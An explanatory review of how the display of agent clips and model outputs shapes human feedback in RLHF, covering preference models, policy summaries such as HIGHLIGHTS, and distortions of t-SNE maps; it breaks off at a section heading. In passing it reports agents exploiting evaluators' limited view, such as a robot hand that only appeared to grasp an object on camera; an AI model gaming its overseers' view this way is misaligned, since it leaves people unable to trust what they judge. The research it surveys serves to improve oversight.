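# How displays of agent behaviour and model outputs shape human feedback and control

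## How human feedback depends on what the evaluator is shown

In machine learning, human feedback is people's judgement of a system's behaviour, given either to train the system or to check its work. The people who give it, called evaluators, seldom see everything the system did. They judge the part that software selects, turns into a video or text, and shows on a screen next to some buttons.

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the interface as a two-way channel. It shows the system's outputs to a person and returns the person's judgements in a form that a learning algorithm can use. Designers filter and abstract the outputs so that people can understand them, but this makes the display less faithful to what the system did.

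### Agents, responses and rewards

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that acts step by step in an environment, for instance by moving a simulated robot or playing a video game. At each step it receives an observation and picks an action using its policy, a rule that is usually a neural network. The sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory, and a clip shows part of one. Each step is also given a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

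Evaluators can usually read a language model's response to a prompt from start to finish. This is harder when the model works as an agent that searches the web and runs programs, because it then produces an execution trace, which records its stated reasoning, tool calls, results and screenshots.

For many tasks nobody knows how to write the reward as a formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score behaviour. One round goes like this:

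1. The current policy acts, and software samples pieces of what it did.
2. The interface shows some of these pieces to an evaluator.
3. The evaluator gives a judgement, most often a pairwise comparison: which of two pieces is better.
4. Developers fit the reward model so that its scores predict the judgements collected so far.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to earn more of the predicted reward, and the changed policy supplies new behaviour for the next round.

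Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games using human judgements collected in rounds during training. With 700 judgements per robot task, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward. Collecting judgements in rounds mattered. When the team collected them all at the start of training, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, which led to endless rallies.

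In the best-known example from this work, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips while the evaluator saw roughly one percent of its behaviour. According to OpenAI's blog post on the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took about 900 judgements and less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of experience. Each judgement compared two 1.5-second clips, so the evaluator saw about 45 minutes of footage. Training relied on the reward model's extrapolation for the rest.

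The display also limits what evaluators can judge. The standard robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. The learned reward can reflect a property missing from the display only if that property happens to correlate with something visible.

### From a choice to a score

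To fit a reward model, developers need an assumption about how scores lead to choices. The usual one is a logistic formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model for pairs and as Boltzmann rationality in its general form:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The left side is the probability that the evaluator prefers clip A to clip B. The terms r(A) and r(B) are the clips' total rewards, and β, the rationality coefficient, sets how reliably evaluators choose the clip with the higher reward. If r(A) is 0.8 and r(B) is 0.5, the difference is 0.3, so at β = 1 the evaluator prefers A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 0.57. At β = 10 the exponent becomes −3 and the probability rises to about 0.95. The choice is random at β = 0, and the probability of preferring A approaches 1 as β increases.

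To fit the formula, the algorithm looks for scores that make the known choices likely. Christiano and colleagues corrected the formula by assuming that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, which caps the predicted probability of choosing any clip at 0.95.

Most work sets β to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers cannot estimate β from ordinary comparisons. This follows from the formula, since multiplying β by ten and dividing all rewards by ten leaves every prediction unchanged. Estimating β requires a calibration round in which people judge by a reward that the researchers already know.

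*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports such calibrations with simulated and real people. In simulated grid worlds, a fitted β gave much better results than the default of 1 when the feedback was poor. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. If an evaluator mistakenly picks the clip worth 0.5, that choice has a probability of 0.43 under the true rewards at β = 1, so the learner treats it as ordinary. At β = 10 the probability is below 0.05, and the same mistake becomes strong evidence against the true rewards.

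### Noise, and what a display can do to it

Noise here means the part of an evaluator's answers that would change on another day even if the options stayed the same. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study of chatbots that remember their users, measures this noise directly.

In this 2026 study, ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs of responses again without seeing their earlier choices. They made the same choice in 68% of 75 repeats. Someone who picks a favoured response with probability 0.8 each time would agree with themselves at that rate (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). In the formula, β times the reward difference would then be about 1.4. This equivalence is rough because some pairs are harder than others. Participants repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called a response "much better", but only 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly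 better".

A display can raise this noise by making the difference between two options hard to see, or lower it by making the difference clear. For example, Christiano and colleagues noticed that raters took a while to understand what was happening in very short clips. With single frames, the team would have needed far more comparisons to get the same result. In the game Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, and the team suspects that short clips of the game were confusing.

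Ghosal and colleagues argue that β should depend on the task and the interface. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which presents a configurable feedback interface, writes β as a weighted sum of effects from the feedback type, the task and the progress of training, and allows more terms. Direct evidence that the interface matters is limited. Ghosal and colleagues varied the type of feedback, such as demonstrations against comparisons, but did not compare two interfaces for the same judgement.

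Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats all mistakes as random, although cognitive biases push many people towards the same mistake. Random errors tend to cancel out as judgements accumulate. But if a misleading display leads 70% of evaluators to choose the clip worth 0.5, more judgements of that pair only reinforce the wrong order in the reward model, whatever positive β its developers assume. Horter and colleagues therefore use a language model to estimate how likely each judgement is to reflect a bias, and lower β for those that are probably biased. In tests on data with mostly biased labels, the resulting models chose the unbiased answer more often.

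Real annotation data contain errors that lean in a particular direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often form an answer on the spot from cues in the context. They found systematic inconsistency in two RLHF datasets, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Standard checks may miss these problems. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice that researchers had swapped their recorded preferences, and the usual metrics for reward models barely changed when labels were unstable.

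### The standard layouts

Three layouts set the pattern for collecting comparisons. All three are history by now, though much current work still resembles them.

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two clips at a time, each one to two seconds long. Contractors pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, up for a tie and down for "can't tell", and took three to five seconds on average. A choice put all the weight on one clip, a tie split it evenly, and "can't tell" removed the pair from the training data. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only what they saw: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For a task about balancing a pendulum, they warned that the pendulum would often be out of view and told contractors to rate a visible, upright pendulum above one they could not see, so the ratings depended partly on whether the pendulum was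 in the frame.

The standard example for text is the web page used to collect Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two responses at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. The page also asked how strong each preference was, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and treated all others as equal, so most of the information about strength never reached the reward model. Crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Crowdworkers also often preferred responses with dead links, which look the same as working links until someone clicks them.

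In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues gave labelers lists of four to nine responses to rank. Each ranking yields a comparison for every pair in the list, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Showing responses in lists saved labour, but it also meant the team had to change how they trained the reward model. Comparisons from one list overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by keeping all the comparisons from each list in one batch.

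InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The difference between this and Anthropic's 63% is not good evidence that ranked lists work better, because the tasks and the people differed, and the lower figure measures agreement between crowdworkers and researchers. Experts also disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each pair of long research reports, and any two of them agreed on 71.4% of pairs on average.

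Newer annotation pages often show more material alongside the responses. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer search queries at the Chinese platform RedNote. Their annotation page shows the query, the candidate responses, the model's analysis of what the user wants, and the reference notes that the search retrieved. Annotators first score each response separately on points such as factual grounding and safety, then rank the responses side by side.

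Extra material, such as an automatic grader's reasoning, can help annotators catch a plausible falsehood, but it can also persuade them to accept one. Wu and colleagues therefore have a blind group score responses without the grader's reasoning and an assisted group score them with that reasoning and its citations. Senior experts settle the conflicts. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collects judgements on how language model agents handle private information, addresses the same risk by requiring annotators to commit to an answer before they see an AI analysis. They may revise their answer afterwards.

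### Shi's five stages

*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) proposes a reference model that divides the path from system to evaluator and back into five stages. A pair of clips of the backflipping robot can illustrate these stages.

*Data sampling* determines which behaviour the evaluator sees. In the 2017 system, software drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it would show. Three reward models predicted the winner of each pair, and the evaluator saw the pairs for which those predictions had the highest variance. Shi's table lists this step as random sampling, but Christiano and colleagues used random sampling as a control condition.

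*Visual transformation* turns the selected data into something a person can look at. Here a renderer turns recorded robot motion into two short videos. Shi counts this as showing the raw data directly, and has heavier processing in mind for this stage, such as a second AI model that summarises a long output. But even plain rendering loses information, such as the torques, which the viewer can't see.

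*Interactive display* shows the result on the page and usually lets the evaluator go from the picture back to the underlying data. Shi's table has only a dash in this column for the two robot clips. *Analysis and interaction* covers what the evaluator does before and while answering, such as watching both jumps, comparing the landings and pressing a key. In the last stage, *feedback*, the software converts the keypress into a training label, and developers refit the reward model.

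Separating the stages makes it easier to identify where a fault arose. An evaluator may prefer the worse backflip because the sampled segment ended before the landing, or because the camera view hid the landing. More careful evaluators would not fix either problem. The OpenAI blog post reports an example of the camera problem, in which a robot hand only seemed to grasp an object.

Shi argues more broadly that alignment research treats the interface as an "implementation detail", although it affects the quality of the feedback and the speed of collecting it. The older papers partly support this. Christiano and colleagues put their instructions to contractors in an appendix, and Bai and colleagues did the same with much of the detail on their interface. But researchers did give the interface some attention. Christiano and colleagues tuned the length of their clips, and Ouyang and colleagues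 rebuilt part of their training around a ranked list. Shi relies on examples like these and does not count how often researchers neglect the interface.

The paper's table compares the design choices of six interfaces stage by stage, but it does not measure whether any of those choices improves the feedback. The six are the three standard layouts, a tool for ranking clusters of states, and two interfaces that Shi helped to build, one for comparing whole groups of robot behaviours and one that breaks responses into separate claims. Shi calls the table "a preliminary exploration" and not an exhaustive list.

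## Choosing which moments of an agent's behaviour to show

Evaluators can't notice a fault in an agent's behaviour if the software doesn't show it to them. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) explain that simply playing recordings of an agent doesn't work because much of the footage is dull. A self-driving car might sit in traffic for an hour, for example, and viewers may give up or stop paying attention before anything important happens.

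The best moments to show depend on what the display is for. Random sampling mostly shows what the agent does most often. Sampling by ensemble disagreement is meant to find the comparisons that will teach a reward model the most. A policy summary, a small set of states or clips, is meant to give a person an overall picture of how the agent behaves.

### Choosing pairs to train a reward model

The 2017 backflip system chose pairs of clips by ensemble disagreement. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) gives the measure as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of reward models that predict clip A will win. This is the variance of their binary predictions. With three models, the disagreement is 0 if all agree and 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22, if they split two to one.

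This measure can go wrong in two ways. If all the models make the same wrong prediction about a pair, the pair scores zero and the evaluator never gets to correct them. The models can also disagree about two clips that are almost equally good, and the evaluator's answer then does little to improve them. Christiano and colleagues called their method "a crude approximation" and found that it made performance worse in some tasks. They would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be. The 2021 paper considers one such estimate, information gain, which measures how much an answer is expected to narrow down the possible reward functions.

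The gains from disagreement sampling varied in later tests. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), it beat random sampling on a simulated running robot when training began with 25, 50 or 100 comparisons. The advantage was smaller at 25 and 100, probably because 25 comparisons are too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without careful selection. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), disagreement sampling helped in some robot tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference in others.

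*LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several teachers with different priorities, got only a modest gain from picking the most uncertain pairs out of a pool ten times larger. The amount of behaviour in each comparison mattered much more. This suggests using longer clips, but LEMUR's teachers are sets of reward weights rather than people, who may find longer clips harder to judge.

An interface that compares groups of clips needs a score for groups instead of pairs. In either case, the clips give a poor overall picture of the agent, because software picks the ones the reward models are most uncertain about rather than the ones that would best inform a viewer.

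### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) lists 13 works that summarise a policy with short sequences of behaviour and 8 that use single critical states. Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm belongs to the first group, and several later studies use it as their baseline.

The algorithm relies on action values, also called Q-values. An action value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward it will get if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. The importance of a state s is the gap between the best and the worst action available there:

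$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose an agent can take three actions, with values 10, 9 and 8.5. The importance is 10 − 8.5 = 1.5, so the choice hardly matters. If the values are 10, 2 and −5, the importance is 10 − (−5) = 15, and a wrong move would lead to a much worse result.

In the experiments, each summary had room for five clips of 40 states each. HIGHLIGHTS filled it like this:

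1. The agent plays in a simulator while the algorithm keeps the 40 most recent states in memory and computes the importance of each new one.
2. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the new state goes in. If the summary is full, the state goes in only if it is more important than the least important entry, which it replaces.
3. The algorithm waits for ten more states and then saves the clip. Viewers therefore see 29 states before the important one and ten after it.
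4. It considers no new state until 50 have passed, so that clips don't overlap.
5. It repeats this for 50 simulated games.

For example, if the five entries have importances of 15, 12, 9, 7 and 4, a state with importance 1.5 changes nothing, while a state with importance 10 replaces the 4. If a crisis happens 30 states after a minor event enters the summary, the algorithm skips the crisis because of the waiting period in step 4, and the clip of the minor event ends too early to include it.

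The basic algorithm can also fill all five places with near-copies of the same event. Amir and Amir's diversity variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, finds the entry most similar to the new state and replaces it only if the new state is more important. Suppose a Pac-Man summary contains an escape from a ghost (importance 15) and a chance to eat a power pellet (4), and then a second, similar escape (14) occurs. The basic algorithm would replace the pellet with the second escape. The variant compares the two escapes and keeps the first, so the pellet stays in the summary. This only works if designers can define how similar two states are, for instance by the distance between lists of features.

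Several later studies also changed the importance formula. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), which pairs summaries with bars showing the parts of the expected reward, defines importance as the gap in value between the best and second-best actions. The original formula uses the worst action instead of the second-best, so an action with a low value everywhere makes every state look important. With values of 10, 9 and −5, the original formula gives 15 and the new one gives 1. But with values of 10, 10 and −5, the new formula gives zero, even if the third action is fatal.

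A well-chosen clip can still confuse viewers. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which selects clips by several criteria besides importance, reports that users sometimes couldn't tell which part of the behaviour a clip was meant to highlight.

### Whether summaries help people choose an agent

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three Ms. Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, which averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents without seeing their scores, then chose one to play on their behalf and earned a bonus if they picked the better one.

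The first experiment, with 40 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS with random clips and with the first clips the agent produced. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with the first clips, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when participants compared the 400-episode agent with the 2,000-episode agent. The first clips were most misleading for the easiest pair, probably because the best agent took more risks early in the game and participants thought it would soon lose.

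In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips overall. The diversity variant beat the basic version on the hardest pair, the 200-episode agent against the 400-episode agent, but the two versions did not differ significantly on the other pairs.

Participants were often no more confident with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, even when they made better choices with it. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out. If so, asking evaluators how sure they feel is a poor way to check a selection method.

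### Showing where two agents disagree

Summarising each agent separately can make unequal agents look alike. Two decent agents often rate the same states as important, such as a narrow escape, and act the same way in them. Their summaries then show the same good moves, even if one agent plays much worse the rest of the time. If the summaries show different situations, viewers can't tell how the other agent would have acted in each one.

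*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) builds a single summary of two agents from the states where they choose different actions. One agent, the leader, plays the game, and at every step the algorithm checks what the other agent would do. When their choices differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps, starting with the action it chose. The algorithm records this branch, returns the game to the state where they disagreed, and continues with the leader. The agents later swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

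The algorithm ranks disagreements by comparing the states where the two branches end. It rescales each agent's action values to run from 0 to 1, then adds the two agents' valuations of each end state. The importance of a disagreement is the difference between the two sums. If the agents rate the leader's end state at 0.9 and 0.8, and the other end state at 0.3 and 0.2, the importance is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. If a car passes another on the left in one branch and on the right in the other, but both branches end in similar states, the importance is close to zero.

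In the first of Amitai and Amir's two studies, 74 people chose the better of two agents playing Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. The pairs came from three agents, which averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. For all three pairs, people who saw disagreement summaries chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. The HIGHLIGHTS group often thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because of a single clip in which it hopped back and forth between logs.

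The second study offers weaker evidence. In it, 45 people watched cars on a highway and judged which of two agents showed more of a certain trait, such as keeping its distance. Disagreement summaries did significantly better for one of the two pairs of agents, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one car happened to contain only clips from the bottom lane. Disagreement summaries could also mislead by chance. In one, a car looked inconsiderate because its lane was empty in the clips, which let it drive faster.

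Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, applied the same idea to a single agent before and after feedback. Over five rounds, 280 participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each round, software proposed the pre-trained policy that best matched the corrections. Some participants were told only that the agent had changed. The others saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. They saw both policies on the board where they had given feedback, on a random board, or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

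When an update had made the agent worse overall, participants who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the feedback board did so 42.0% of the time, which is below chance. The feedback board was better for judging performance on that board alone. When the update had helped there, participants who saw the feedback board chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the board with the largest difference. Participants also rated the feedback board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent.

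But Solomon and colleagues used the true reward to find the board with the largest difference. In RLHF, software would have to use the reward model instead, and that model may contain the same errors that made the update harmful.

### How viewers fill in the gaps

A summary shows an agent in a few situations, and viewers have to guess what it would do in others. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of guessing. In imitation learning, the viewer expects the agent to do what it did in similar states. In inverse reinforcement learning, the viewer infers the agent's goal and predicts which actions would achieve it. For each method, the team built summaries that let a program using that method reconstruct the agent's policy as accurately as possible.

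Programs generally did best with summaries made for their own method. On nine test questions about an agent moving across coloured tiles, they predicted 78% to 100% of actions with a matching summary and 11% to 22% with a mismatched one.

Results with people were less clear. The team asked 147 participants to predict an agent's actions in nine new situations. In one task, a simulator of HIV treatment with disguised names, the agent chose drugs based on six blood markers. For this task, 78% of participants described comparing similar cases, and only one participant described inferring a goal. Participants given the imitation summary got 45% right, compared with 33% for those given the other summary and 25% expected from guessing.

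In the tile task, participants were correct 38% of the time with one summary and 37% with the other, compared with 20% for guessing. More people described inferring a goal (27%) than comparing cases (15%), and the first group was correct more often (66% compared with 27%). Participants chose their own methods, so those who inferred a goal may simply have understood the task better. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it navigated only by tile colour.

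Designers therefore can't assume that if a summary lets a program reconstruct a policy, it will also let a person do so. Even with the better summary in the HIV task, people were wrong more than half the time.

### Summaries in words and summaries of teams

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) replaces clips with text. Fixed rules turn each observation and action from 50 episodes into a written description, and a language model summarises the patterns it finds. One summary described an agent that followed the wall on its right.

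To check the generated summaries, six reinforcement learning researchers watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote their own. With half credit for partial matches, the generated summaries covered 81% of the researchers' points, and the researchers confirmed 82% of the points in the generated summaries. None confirmed a claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". These figures measure agreement more than truth, because two minutes of video can't confirm or refute every claim about 50 episodes.

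In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the language model's text summary to a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video for understanding an agent. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the two when participants had to pick out the agent that a summary described. For one of the three agents, readers of the text were more confident without being significantly more accurate. Some participants liked that the text explained why the agent acted as it did, but the model was given only a record of what the agent did, so any reasons in the text were guesses. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), the published version of this work, presents text as a new paradigm for interpreting agents. The identification results test this claim better than the preference figure does, and they show only that text did about as well as video.

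Teams of agents make selection harder, because a clip of one agent may not show how its actions depend on the others. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises the behaviour of teams in which each agent acts on what it can see nearby, using a diagram of the tasks the team completed, who completed them, and which tasks had to come first. Suppose one robot clears a path and then lifts a beam, while another puts out a fire and then helps with the beam. The diagram places clearing the path and putting out the fire before lifting the beam, but doesn't specify which of those two tasks came first.

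In a study, 20 people answered questions about which robots did which tasks and in what order. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new summaries and 3.1 with separate flowcharts for each agent, but they rated the new summaries significantly higher only on completeness. A second study, with 21 people, tested written answers to questions such as when a team performs a task. Participants made better predictions when these answers also listed conditions that *may* apply, and they also gave these answers higher ratings.

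The display in the first study showed the three most frequent plans from 100 episodes. This works if a few plans account for most episodes. In the largest rescue scenario that Boggess and colleagues simulated, with nine agents and seven tasks, each of the 100 episodes produced a different diagram, so the top three would cover only three episodes.

### Failures that never reach the summary

HIGHLIGHTS measures a state's importance as the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action values, and these values may be wrong in the situations where the agent fails. Suppose the true values of three actions are 10, 2 and −5, but the agent estimates them at 10, 9 and 8.5. The true importance is 15, but the algorithm computes 1.5 and leaves the state out, so the viewer doesn't see a danger that the agent has misjudged.

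Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem, and one of their results is consistent with it. Participants rated HIGHLIGHTS summaries as significantly more helpful than the alternatives only for the best agent. The less trained agents may have had worse action values, but they also had fewer skills to show. Amir and Amir suggest combining importance values from several agents. The disagreement method does this with two agents, but it still fails when both make the same mistake, because it never considers states where they choose the same action.

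Rare failures are missing for the simpler reason that they seldom occur in the episodes a summary draws on. If an agent fails in one episode out of 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in 50 independent episodes is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. Both HIGHLIGHTS and the written summaries drew on 50 episodes. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 3,000 episodes, and the summary might still leave the failure out. When a summary does include a rare event, viewers can't tell that it is rare. Amir and Amir therefore recommend showing how likely each situation is, so that people don't give a single event too much weight.

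Running more episodes won't reveal a failure if the simulator never produces the situation that causes it. Saulières describes methods that search for such situations, for example by changing the agent's starting state. Another approach uses formal verification to check mathematically whether a network meets a stated requirement, and shows the user a state where it doesn't. This can reveal a failure that no simulated run contained, but only if someone has thought to write down the requirement.

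## Maps of many behaviours and comparison by groups

Software can draw all the sampled behaviour on one map and let the evaluator choose what to look at, instead of picking a few clips for them. Similar behaviours sit close together on the map, so the evaluator can judge a whole group at once. This works only if the behaviours in a group deserve about the same reward, which depends on how the software measures similarity and draws the map.

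### Ranking clusters of states

*Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) tested comparison by groups with simulated robots. In each round, a web page shows 2,000 states as dots on a scatter plot. When the evaluator hovers over a dot, an image of the robot in that state appears. The evaluator circles clusters of similar states with a lasso tool, then types in the order of the clusters from worst to best.

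The software turns this ranking into pairwise comparisons by pairing every state in a cluster with every state in the clusters ranked below it. Five clusters of 20 states form 10 pairs of clusters, each with 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of states, so one ranking yields 4,000 comparisons. Many of these are nearly identical, so they provide much less information than 4,000 separate judgements. The team also tried asking people to give each cluster a numerical reward, which they found difficult, and to compare two clusters at a time, which worked less well than ranking.

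Two networks determine where the dots go. One learns to give similar-looking images similar lists of numbers. The other is the reward model, whose internal representation is added after the first round. A projection method called t-SNE then reduces the combined lists to two dimensions. As the reward model improved, states with similar rewards moved closer together and became easier to lasso. But if the reward model wrongly treats two kinds of state as equally good, they may appear close together on the map, and the evaluator may lasso them together.

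Zhang and colleagues compared cluster ranking with judging one pair of images at a time, mostly using simulated evaluators. For a robot arm reaching for a point, cluster ranking matched the best result from single pairs in 1,330 seconds of human time instead of 3,345, about 2.5 times as fast. For a cheetah-like robot standing on its head, cluster ranking took 1,800 seconds instead of 12,489, about 7 times as fast.

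The team estimated the times by timing real people for a few rounds of cluster ranking and assuming three seconds for each single comparison. Real people trained agents on only two of the three tasks, and the results were similar to or better than the simulated ones. The simulated evaluator for single pairs never made mistakes, which favoured the older method, but it compared still images. Christiano and colleagues had needed far more comparisons with single frames than with clips, so the advantage over comparing clips could be smaller.

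Still images also limit what people can teach. One frame can show that a robot is standing on its head, but not that it has completed a backflip, so a map for tasks like backflips has to show whole sequences.

### Measuring the distance between two sequences

A state is a list of numbers, such as joint angles and positions, so software can easily compute the distance between two states. Trajectories are harder to compare because they can differ in length, for instance when one robot falls early, and because the same movement can start at different times.

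The usual solution is dynamic time warping, which stretches both sequences by repeating elements until they have the same length. Of all the ways to do this, it uses the one that makes the matched elements most similar. The algorithm fills in a table step by step:

$$D(i,j) = d(x_i, y_j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

D(i, j) is the smallest total distance for matching the first i elements of sequence x with the first j elements of y, and d is the distance between two states. The three options in the brackets repeat an element of y, repeat an element of x, or move forward in both.

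*Time Warp Edit Distance with Stiffness Adjustment for Time Series Matching* gives an example with the sequences [1], [1, 2] and [1, 2, 2]. The distance from [1] to [1, 2] is 1. The distance from [1, 2] to [1, 2, 2] is 0, because repeating the 2 makes them identical. The algorithm matches [1] with [1, 2, 2] by using the 1 three times, which gives a distance of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

Time warping adds no distance for lingering, so a robot that stands still for two seconds before hopping can be at distance zero from one that hops almost at once, even if the evaluator cares about speed. *TRAJEDI* (2018), a paper on comparing trajectories, describes time warping as a measure for cases where time is unimportant.

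The example also breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The direct distance from [1] to [1, 2, 2] is 2, but the distance through [1, 2] is 1 + 0 = 1. Straight-line distances on a flat map always obey this rule, so no such map can show all three distances correctly. *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound* (2008) found that 20% or 15% of triples of random-walk sequences broke the rule, depending on the version of the distance. It found no violations in two other types of sequence, so how much this matters depends on the data.

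### What a flat map distorts

Flattening the data to two dimensions also distorts them. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the two directions in which the data vary most. This can shrink the distances between points but not increase them, so points far apart on the map really are different. But two behaviours that differ only in a dropped direction appear at the same spot. If robots differ mostly in how far they travel, for example, PCA may hide a small but important difference in how they land.

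T-SNE tries to keep each point's neighbours close to it. It first computes how much of point i's neighbourhood belongs to point j:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}}$$

In this formula, d is the distance in the original data and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Users control σ through a setting called perplexity, which roughly corresponds to the number of neighbours. The algorithm then moves the dots until the neighbourhoods on the map match these values as closely as it can.

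Clusters in a t-SNE map can look much more distinct than they are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that nobody can infer from the map how strongly the original data are clustered. The proof uses the fact that adding the same number C to every squared distance doesn't change the similarities t-SNE computes. The addition multiplies the top of the similarity formula and every term at the bottom by the same factor, which cancels out.

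Suppose that points in the same cluster are a distance of 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes these distances to about 10.05 and 10.44. Points in different clusters are now only 4% farther apart than points in the same cluster, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same map. An evaluator who sees two well-separated groups of clips may therefore be looking at behaviours that barely differ.

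T-SNE can also hide outliers, and on a map of behaviour an outlier might be the only clip in which a robot does something dangerous. Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier is by dividing its distance from the other points by the diameter of those points. They proved that, for large datasets, this ratio can't go much above 3.3 on a t-SNE map, however large it is in the data. In their experiments, the ratio on the map seldom passed 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 payment-system users, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart.

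*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about outliers. Based on a review of earlier evaluations, it recommends t-SNE for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, and PCA for judging distances and density. The advice on outliers relies on a user study in which people spotted them best with t-SNE and the related method UMAP. The two results are compatible if t-SNE separates many ordinary outliers from their neighbours but hides how extreme they are. The payment example is still a good reason not to rely on t-SNE alone for a safety check.

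t-SNE is suited to drawing a loop around a cluster, as in Zhang and colleagues' interface, but not to concluding that two clusters behave very differently because they are far apart. Jeon and colleagues examined 136 visual analytics papers and found this kind of misreading in many of them. More than 40% of the 136 papers gave no reason for choosing their projection method.

### Grouping behaviours in a tree

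Hierarchical clustering produces groups without a flat map. It starts with every behaviour as its own group, then repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one is left. The merges form a tree, so a user can pick a small group of near-identical jumps or a larger group of all jumps.

A tree also distorts the similarities between behaviours. Each behaviour sits on a single branch, even if it also resembles behaviours on another. The two halves of any branch can swap places without changing the tree, so behaviours drawn next to each other may have little in common.

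Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested PCA, t-SNE and hierarchical clustering on robot trajectories aligned with dynamic time warping. In ten cases where they knew the true reward, they measured how much the reward varied within each group. It varied significantly less in groups taken directly from the hierarchical clustering tree than in groups that a clustering algorithm found on the PCA or t-SNE maps. This is the right property to test, because judging a group as a whole assumes that its members deserve similar rewards. However, a person selecting groups on the PCA or t-SNE maps with a lasso tool might have picked different ones than the algorithm did.

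### A radial chart linked to groups of videos

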